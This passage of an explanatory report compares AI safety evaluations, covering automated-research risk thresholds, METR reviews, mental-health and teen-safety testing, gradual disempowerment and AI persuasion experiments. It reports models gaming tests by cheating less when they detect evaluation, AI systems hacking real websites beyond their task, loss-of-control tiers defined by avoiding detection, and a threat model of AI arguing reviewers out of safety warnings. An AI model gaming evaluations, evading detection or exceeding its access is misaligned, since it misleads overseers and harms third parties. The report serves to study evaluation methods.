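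Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" and judged, with less confidence than before, that its models had not met the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed.

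One of its tests, CoBench, measures whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company left out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the rest, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

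On a broader index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Its lead therefore looks smaller on the index than on CoBench. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for the company's own work. If so, the index understates the capabilities that matter for this threshold.

Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. It mainly fears a loop in which AI repeatedly speeds up AI research, producing an effective scale-up of a thousandfold to ten billionfold within a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold scale-up, that would be three to ten and a half years of progress in one year. This path would end with an AI system that designs its own successor without human help, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as neither here yet nor inevitable.

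### What outsiders could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of automated research twice. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

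METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

If a ninefold scale-up is normal, that range runs from about 17-fold to 729-fold a year. At the low end, Anthropic is well short of its threshold. At the high end, it is close to the thousandfold scale-up at which its main concern begins. The estimate is enough to justify preparing for the worse case, but it is too uncertain to establish which case is true.

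Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company explained that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a good reason for secrecy if faster progress is the danger, but a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its competitors would have the same reason.

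METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows how much an outside assessment can depend on the developer. METR (2026) relied mainly on its own earlier findings and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten working days to run a few tests itself. In one, the model did open-ended research and wrote a report. In another, it took part in a limited version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

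*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find gaps in its argument, but not evidence that the company missed or left out.

### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

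OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model can reliably finish complex tasks, though not as well as an expert, and deceives people only in narrow situations where testers push it to. A Tier 2 model does about as well as a human expert on long, complex projects and can reliably avoid detection. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and people can no longer rule out that it is escaping their control. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" except where they concern AI self-improvement.

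Each of OpenAI's tiers combines skill at work with skill at deception, so the descriptions leave unclear where to place a model that might outperform leading scientists but still be easy to catch in a lie. Anthropic's misalignment threshold also requires some capacity for subterfuge, but gives more weight to how much people rely on a system and what it can access. It is therefore better suited to a weaker model with broad access, which may be more dangerous than a brilliant one without it. OpenAI's tiers are easier to turn into tests because testers don't need to know how each customer will use the model.

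OpenAI acknowledges that its tests measure proxies for a model's risk. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do, since better tools or instructions might bring out more. If that result is strictly a minimum, a low score alone rules nothing out. It is reassuring only if the model falls so far short of the threshold that better tools are unlikely to close the gap.

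That margin is disappearing. Anthropic wrote in February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached its earlier threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said that the company's best task-based tests had "saturated", meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. In November, a METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found these capabilities harder to measure.

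OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. Anthropic judged in August that its threshold was unmet, relying on evidence such as its own engineers' views on what the models could replace. OpenAI's rule is safer when tests stop working, but a company that applied it everywhere would soon place every strong model in the top tier.

### What models tend to do

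Propensity tests become more important once testers can no longer rule out a capability. In one experiment from Anthropic's August report, described by Mowshowitz, researchers trained an early version of the model Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. It then cheated more than it had before the training on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. When the researchers presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the test rewarded not cheating. The version without this training cheated about as often either way. The version with the training seemed fairly well behaved when nothing suggested a score or a grader.

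The experiment shows that a model that tends to misbehave can still get a reassuring propensity score. Because the researchers made this model untrustworthy on purpose, the result cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary models act this way.

Ordinary models also notice when they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control.

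The second finding is more serious. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 29% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1.4%, which is not far off. If it suspects 90% of the tests that matter most, they will measure 0.2% and underestimate the rate tenfold.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. The AI hacked real websites in three incidents, which staff discovered only in a later review. If each incident was a separate run, the rate is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a planned test with 1,000 runs would have had only a 2% chance of catching at least one.

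In AISI's accident in July, by contrast, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one run in five, almost 10,000 times as high. The tasks differed, and AISI had switched off the filters against hacking, so neither figure is the general propensity of Anthropic's models. A propensity score describes a model in a particular situation, so evaluators who want to draw conclusions about humanity's survival have to extrapolate from it to situations that nobody has tested.

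### What a focus on humanity leaves out

An evaluator can ask whether sabotage makes a global catastrophe more likely without asking who would suffer first. If AI agents began attacking computers across the internet, the first victims would probably be people who depend on old software that no security staff protect, such as patients of a small clinic. When the referent is humanity, their losses count mainly as a warning of something worse. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's claim that known misalignment causes little expected harm only if the claim is limited to catastrophes, because there is also plenty of smaller harm.

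These evaluations can also leave out disasters short of global scale. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers those that could have consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. A new weapon that could kill at most a tenth as many people would fall below that threshold, even though it would be among the deadliest ever made. Cyberattacks are not among the main dangers in the August report, though Anthropic tests for them elsewhere. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd but accepts that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough.

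Anthropic's misalignment scenario also excludes honest mistakes and careless code. Mowshowitz objects that much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a side effect. An AI system that breaks something important while pursuing an ordinary task may do as much harm as one that breaks it on purpose.

Evaluations that take the species as their referent are still concerned with states. The first danger Anthropic lists for automated research is a shift in power within or between nations, and its example is an authoritarian regime gaining a lasting lead in AI. Many people would share that fear, but citizens of other countries might be just as worried about an American company or government with the same lead. Hobson and Corry's complaint about who gets to speak for humanity applies here.

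### Losing influence without an incident

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep many of them reasonably content, and a company needs workers, who can strike, and customers, who can leave. If AI does the work, these institutions have less reason to serve people, and people may become unable to change course.

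On Kulveit and colleagues' view, this could happen even if AI advisers did what people asked, including warning them and defending their interests, because obedient AI does not remove competition. A company that keeps people in charge may be slower than its rivals and lose its customers, even if everyone involved would prefer that companies kept people in charge.

Another reply is that people can have influence without working, as pensioners do by voting and owning property. This is a fair objection to the idea that unemployment alone would make people powerless. But pensioners live in states that still need other people's labour and taxes, and nobody knows how well a state that needed neither would protect their rights.

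None of the tests described so far would detect gradual disempowerment, because every AI system involved could pass them all. Society-wide measures would be better evidence, such as the share of national income that goes to wages, or how often officials overrule an AI recommendation. The observatories that the Paris signatories wanted are closer to this than a capability test is. Gradual disempowerment is in one respect easier to study than a sudden takeover, since its precursors appear in ordinary statistics that governments can follow for years. But it is hard to know when the loss of influence becomes irreversible. A falling wage share could mean that people are losing their influence, or that they are retiring early because they share in the profits.

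### Small probabilities and permanent losses

The argument for all this testing is that people can recover from most mistakes but not from extinction. Delaying a model for a month over an imaginary danger postpones its benefits by a month, while delaying it over a real one may save everyone. The possible loss also includes future generations, who matter a great deal in Sears's account of existential security.

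However, a model can also save lives, so whether to delay it depends on the probability that the delay prevents extinction, which nobody can measure. If a month's delay has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, it saves 8,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today. If the model would have helped doctors save 10,000 people in that month, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents on average. If the chance is one in 10,000, the delay saves 800,000 lives on average and is clearly worthwhile.

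Estimates of that probability vary widely. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives one of the higher ones. Anthropic says its staff have no consensus on how likely the worst effects of automated research are. Experts also disagree about the steps that would lead to those effects. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, reports that some observers expect automated research to bring rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

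Critics can object that probabilities that can't be measured can justify any priority. Someone could claim that slowing AI down has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving humanity defenceless against a natural pandemic that kills everyone. That loss would be as permanent as extinction caused by AI, so multiplying the stakes by the odds gives no reason to prioritise one risk over the other. The choice then depends on which scenario people have worked out in detail.

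The objection is strong against arguments that rely on tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. It is weaker against someone who believes the chance is 10%, because ordinary caution is then enough to justify acting. Few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. But the estimate is very hard to check, because humanity's survival to 2050 would be consistent with both a 10% risk and a 0.01% risk.

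Precursor tests help because they can show sooner that a prediction is wrong. People who expect runaway progress should expect AI research to keep accelerating, while those who doubt it should expect bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against the doubters' view of how fast progress will be, but it does not show that faster progress would end in disaster.

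Such tests are decisive only if developers also keep the thresholds fixed once models get near them. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz did not much object to the new wording, but he expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

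## Evaluations that protect individuals

Harms to individuals happen every day and can be counted, unlike human extinction. Evaluators choose a person or a group, such as depressed teenagers or Swahili speakers, and measure how often a model fails them. The result is usually a rate, or a gap between two groups' rates. Much of the evidence comes from real use after release.

### How a good average can hide a badly served group

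Evaluators "disaggregate" results when they report them separately for each group. For example, a developer might test two versions of a chatbot on the same 1,000 medical questions, 950 in English and 50 in Swahili.

| | Questions | Correct, old version | Correct, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 950 | 912 (96%) | 931 (98%) |
| Swahili | 50 | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 932 (93.2%) | 941 (94.1%) |

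The overall score rises, so a developer who looks only at the bottom row will release the new version. Swahili speakers will then get a correct answer one time in five, half as often as before.

A gap between groups can mislead too. A developer can close a gap between English and other languages by making the English answers worse. The apparent size of a gap also depends on how it is stated. Accuracy of 99% for men and 97% for women sounds almost equal, but women get wrong answers three times as often. Publishing each group's own rate, along with the number of questions behind it, is safer.

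Results for a group are unreliable when they rest on few questions. With 50 questions, a score of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 54%. Testers need about 3,800 questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 88% at the usual 5% significance level. Ten languages, two sexes and three age bands make 60 groups, which would require nearly 230,000 questions. A panel of doctors could not grade that many answers, so the grading would have to be automated.

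### Discrimination and unequal performance

A model discriminates if it treats people worse because of who they are. Testers can check for this by sending it the same job application many times, changing only the applicant's name, and comparing how often it recommends an interview for each name. A model can also perform worse for some people while applying the same rules to everyone, for example because its developer trained it on little text in their language.

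Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes tests for both stereotyping and unequal performance. One test for stereotyping is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which uses short stories about two people from different groups. In a story of this style, an old man and a young man might both ring their bank, and the model is asked which of them had forgotten his password. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. A second version adds a fact that settles the question, which catches models that have learned never to answer. For unequal performance, Anthropic ran two multilingual tests, and it acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

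The bias benchmark is easy to run because every question has a fixed answer, but its questions about stereotypes are very different from what people usually ask a model. A model can therefore pass it and still advise a woman to ask for a lower salary than a man with the same experience.

Treating users equally can itself be a problem. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT between July and September 2026, about half before OpenAI launched a version for teenagers on 18 August and half after. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* reports no detectable difference between the answers given to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. On one matched set of mental health prompts, the answers had become shorter but harder to read, moving from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. An answer at that level may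 suit the 17-year-old but be too hard for the 13-year-old to follow, even if it is correct.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second *International AI Safety Report* to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the first edition had also covered bias and privacy. They explain that they wanted to complement other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is sensible provided that those other efforts cover the risks the report leaves out.

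### Conversations about mental health

Developers use both single messages and longer conversations to test how a model responds to people in distress. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes three kinds of single messages: those from users in clear danger, harmless ones such as questions about research on suicide prevention, and ambiguous ones such as requests for fiction. The harmless messages matter because a model that refused to discuss suicide at all would do well on the messages from users in danger but fail to help a student, a nurse or a worried parent.

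A conversation can also become harmful gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user talks to the model about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance on the chatbot, and reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that break none of its safety policies. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects.

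However, the share of messages that are safe can make a model look safer than it is. If 99% of its messages are safe and failures are independent, a user who receives 100 messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one that is unsafe. For somebody in a crisis, the share of conversations with no unsafe messages is a more useful measure.

### A weakness that earlier tests missed

When OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 15 August 2025, its standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm, but not emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI created tests for these in time for another update on 3 October, and also ran them on the August version, which people had been using for weeks.

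OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August version gave acceptable answers in 87% of difficult cases involving messages that showed an intent to self-harm. It scored 27% on the new mental health test and 51% on the new emotional reliance test. The old tests did not reveal these weaknesses because none of them covered either subject. The October update raised the two new scores to 93% and 98%, respectively.

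OpenAI chose cases that its models were likely to get wrong, so the August version's 73% failure rate does not apply to distressed users in general. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, another AI model did the grading. OpenAI also wrote the rules, trained the new version to follow them and then scored it by them, so some of the improvement may reflect a better fit to the rules rather than better help.

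Human judges offer a partial check on automated grading. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39% fewer undesired ones from the new model in difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI's automated test implies a fall of almost 90%. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they have different baselines (the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o). But only the clinicians' figure is independent of OpenAI's automatic grader. The clinicians agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time, so on perhaps a quarter of the answers even a perfect grader could not agree with every expert.

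### What happened to the crisis hotlines

Common Sense Media's test shows how much breaking down results can change their interpretation. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers sent these 201 prompts to ChatGPT from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch of the teen version.

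ChatGPT offered at least one such resource in 77% of its answers before the launch and 74% after, a difference of about six answers that could easily be chance. The share of answers that named a hotline fell further, and very unevenly.

| Topic of the prompt | Named a hotline, before | Named a hotline, after |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
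| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

The new version more often told teenagers to involve a trusted adult (94% of answers, up from 87%), and the clinical reviewers judged much of its advice sound. But it also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit disorder, where the experts thought none was necessary.

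The teen settings may not have caused the decline. Common Sense Media points out that the underlying model could have changed between the two rounds, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, midway through the second. Anyone trying to fix the fault needs to know whether the settings or the model caused it, but a depressed 13-year-old gets the same answer in either case.

OpenAI found that Astra handled self-harm better than its predecessor, while Common Sense Media found that it offered fewer hotlines. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI counted messages that broke its policies and Common Sense Media counted missing help. A kind, accurate reply that leaves out the phone number can pass OpenAI's kind of test and fail Common Sense Media's.

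### From a rate to a number of people

OpenAI has also estimated how many of its users are in distress. In October 2025 it reported that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The technology newsletter Platformer multiplied these shares by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

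| | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have not changed in a year. If so, user growth alone has raised the number of people who show signs of suicidal planning each week by 600,000. That number would have stayed constant only if the share had fallen by a third, to 0.10%. None of these people would count under a single-incident rule like California's, however many there were.

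Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several kinds of sign. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because many of the same people appear in more than one week.

Rare signs are also hard to detect accurately. Suppose 0.15% of 1.2 billion users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1.6 million people correctly and 12 million wrongly. Counting the flags would give a share of 1.1% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

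These are counts of people in distress, not of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Some would have been just as ill without it, and some may have got good advice. Estimating the harm also requires knowing what share of answers are bad in real use. If 1% of the 1.8 million received a dangerous answer, that would be 18,000 people a week. OpenAI reported that its update had cut undesired answers about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use, but it did not report how common they were before or after.

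### What chatbots do to people over time

The best way to find out whether chatbots change people's lives is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which chatbot.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a trial in which researchers adjusted the inner workings of an AI model so that it either sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. People who repeatedly talked to the relationship-seeking version became more inclined to seek AI companionship. The difference was 5.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3.2 to 8.5. A single exposure had no detectable effect a month later. Besides asking participants about themselves, the researchers let them choose at the end whether to say goodbye to the AI. Saying goodbye took up participants' time, so choosing to do it gave some sign of attachment.

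This is good evidence that a design choice can make people want more companionship from AI. It is weaker evidence about wellbeing, because wanting to use a chatbot again is not in itself harmful. The comparison between two kinds of AI also cannot show whether either is better or worse than using no AI.

Longer studies come closer to that question but are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered again about a year later. Sustained use of the chatbots as companions predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people helped to explain the link. But the study did not randomly assign people to heavy use. A person may turn to a companion bot because their marriage is failing, and would then look like someone the bot had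 isolated. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, which helps only if the correction's assumptions about those people are right.

There is also evidence of benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several institutions in which students with access to a wellbeing app called Flourish became less lonely over the semester. Students without the app also became less lonely, but to a lesser extent. Without this control group, evaluators would have attributed the whole improvement to the app. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes a similar point about an earlier trial in which people who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it. That trial had no group without the chatbot, so changes in loneliness during it might have happened anyway.

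Together, the studies suggest that "chatbot use" is too broad a category. An app that encourages students to look after themselves and a character that acts as someone's girlfriend may well have opposite effects, and an average over both would hide the difference.

### Sexual images and children's safety

When AI is used to make sexual images of real people, the victim is often someone other than the user. A user might upload a photograph of a classmate or former partner and ask for a sexual version. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok did this with pictures of real people in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues describe such abuse as well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

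Testers could give an image model photographs of consenting adults, ask for sexual versions in several hundred different ways, and report how often the model complies. They cannot run this test with photographs of children, because in many countries making such an image is a crime even for a tester. They can still check how a model handles written requests.

The published results are mostly about text. In the category of sexual content involving minors, OpenAI's October 2025 tests found that the share of acceptable answers to difficult requests rose from 90.6% to 95.9%. OpenAI's later image tests for Astra used harmful requests that combined text with an uploaded picture. Claude produces only text, and Common Sense Media did not test image generation. None of these results measures how often an image tool will alter a stranger's photo to make them appear nude.

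Product features can have the same gap. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a reminder that cautions teenagers before they upload a sensitive picture. The reminder may keep a girl from sharing a picture of herself, but it is unlikely to stop a boy who uploads a picture of her on purpose.

Tests of how a model treats young users are more developed. The Astra system card covers six subjects for users under 18, including sexual content, eating disorders, dangerous challenges and gore, and Astra did better than its predecessor on all of them. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors switched on, but a 13-year-old who has given a false age gets those protections only if OpenAI works out that she is a child.

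Common Sense Media separately tested whether ChatGPT would move apparent minors to its teen version. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework, and stated that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version. A parent who read those replies could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the teen protections were on.

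The teen version of ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it was easier to draw into a relationship indirectly. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered in the role of a partner. A test with only explicit requests would have missed this.

### Testing the model or the product

Some critics argue that harms to individuals depend too much on context to be found by testing a model alone. For example, "How little can I eat before a race?" is a reasonable question from a healthy runner but a worrying one from someone with anorexia. Products also add instructions, filters and alerts that a test of the model alone leaves out.

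Developers' own results support part of this argument. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest models had become somewhat worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changing the instructions it gives them on its website, claude.ai, had largely fixed this. In September it again found that such instructions improved a model's handling of harmful requests. Testing the models without these instructions would have exaggerated the danger to the website's users.

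Companies raise the same objection when outsiders test them. Common Sense Media published an earlier assessment of several chatbots in 2025. Meta replied that the testing ended before it introduced important updates for teenagers (Education Week, 2025). Another company's spokesperson complained that the assessment did not reflect its crisis hotlines, break reminders and alerts to parents.

But that is an argument for testing the product as well, which is feasible. In 2026 Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's alerts to parents by linking more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, then explicitly discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI responded that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked that long and others had not, so the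 result is less clear-cut, but the test revealed the delay, which OpenAI has since added to its help page. No test of the model could have revealed it, because the model does not send the alerts.

Developers can go further because they can see real conversations. OpenAI used them to estimate both the share of users in distress and the effect of its update. Such monitoring intrudes on the privacy of people in distress, and it requires staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

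Tests of the bare model are still worth running because other companies build products on the same models with their own instructions, so a weakness that Anthropic has patched on its website may reappear in their apps. Evaluators can also run these tests before anyone is exposed to the model.

A gradual release is a compromise between the two. A developer could give a new version to 1% of 1.2 billion users, watch for a month and then decide. This would work well for common harms. If one user in 10,000 had a serious bad reaction within the month, the developer would see about 1,200 cases. The invented chatbot flaw described earlier gravely injures one user in a million each year, so the developer should expect only one case among those 12 million people that month, and would probably not recognise it.

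### What user data cannot show

Rates of harm per user are a poor guide to mass-casualty events. A model that helps one user in a billion build a chemical weapon has an excellent safety rate by this measure. If a terrorist attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, a developer that waited for evidence from real use would see no attack in 99 years out of 100. Uplift studies are much more useful for such dangers than records of what users have done.

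Harms to institutions are also hard to see because every user may be content. Suppose a million job applicants let a chatbot write their letters. Each gets a better letter, and a survey would find them all satisfied. But employers can no longer learn anything from the letters, so they go back to hiring people they already know. This hurts applicants without connections, but no single conversation harmed them, and they would have little reason to blame the chatbot.

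Evaluations that take individuals as the security referent leave many of them out if they rely on user data. A tenant may lose a flat because a landlord's software ranked her last. A girl may learn at school that a sexual image of her is circulating, made with an app she has never used. Neither appears in a developer's records as an injured user, so both are missing from the count of harms and from the population used to calculate the rate of harm. To find these people, evaluators would have to look at complaints to schools, police reports and court cases.

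## Manipulation tested under three referents

Manipulation helps isolate the effect of the referent because people worry about it whichever referent they choose. A defence official may fear that a foreign government will use chatbots to sway an election. A parent may fear that a chatbot will talk her son into a bad investment or make him feel guilty for logging off. Someone concerned about humanity may fear that an AI system will win over the staff who check it for faults.

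The table shows how each concern could become a test. The passing results are illustrations, not the rules of any developer or government.

| | State | Individual | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Voters, and through them the country's government | The user | The people who oversee AI, and through them everyone |
| Threat model | A foreign agency runs thousands of chatbot accounts before an election | A chatbot exploits a user's fear or loneliness, for its owner's profit or by accident | An AI system argues a safety reviewer out of acting on a warning |
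| Test | Voters talk with a model that argues for a policy, or have a neutral chat | Users make a financial or health choice after talking with a model or reading a leaflet | Reviewers judge faulty systems, with or without talking to the model |
| Metric | Shift in opinion | Share of users who choose badly; share of replies with manipulative tactics | Share of faulty systems that reviewers approve |
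| Passing result | No larger shift than existing campaign methods produce | No more bad choices than with the leaflet, and almost no manipulative tactics | No more approvals than without the model |

Manipulation is also only one kind of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the kind that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by frightening or misleading them. A user who changes her mind because of good evidence has not been wronged, but a government might still object if a hostile power supplied that evidence to millions of voters a week before an election.

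### The British persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments that researchers at AISI and several universities ran with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 AI models and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side of one of 707 issues to argue and which of eight strategies to use. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

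In the average condition, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to the control group. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved it by 11.8. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

| What the researchers compared | Gain in persuasion, in points |
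|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picked the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

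Personalisation made the least difference, although it is probably the best-known worry about AI and elections. The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

More persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average condition had fewer than one inaccurate claim per conversation. But the inaccurate claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

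A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

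The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

AI also raised more money than canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

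### What these results say about each referent

The experiments are most informative for the state referent because they measured political opinions in a national population, though they did not measure votes. Suppose one party leads by 400,000 votes, and a foreign agency's chatbot changes the vote of one in every 50 people it talks to. Each switch takes a vote from the leader and gives one to the rival, so the agency would need about 200,000 switches, which would require ten million conversations. A chatbot could hold that many, but getting ten million voters to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a stranger is much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues also regard people's willingness to have such conversations as a critical bottleneck.

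The threat also depends on when the conversation takes place. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their later participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. A single conversation a year before an election is therefore a small threat, but an operation in the final days could use the effect before it had faded much.

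For individuals, the experiments show that a capability exists, but not that it hurts anyone. Changing your mind about a policy or giving 21 pence to a children's charity is not an injury, though a fraudster could use the same skill. The more troubling result for users is that, in the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied, and people who cannot tell that they have been misled are unlikely to complain.

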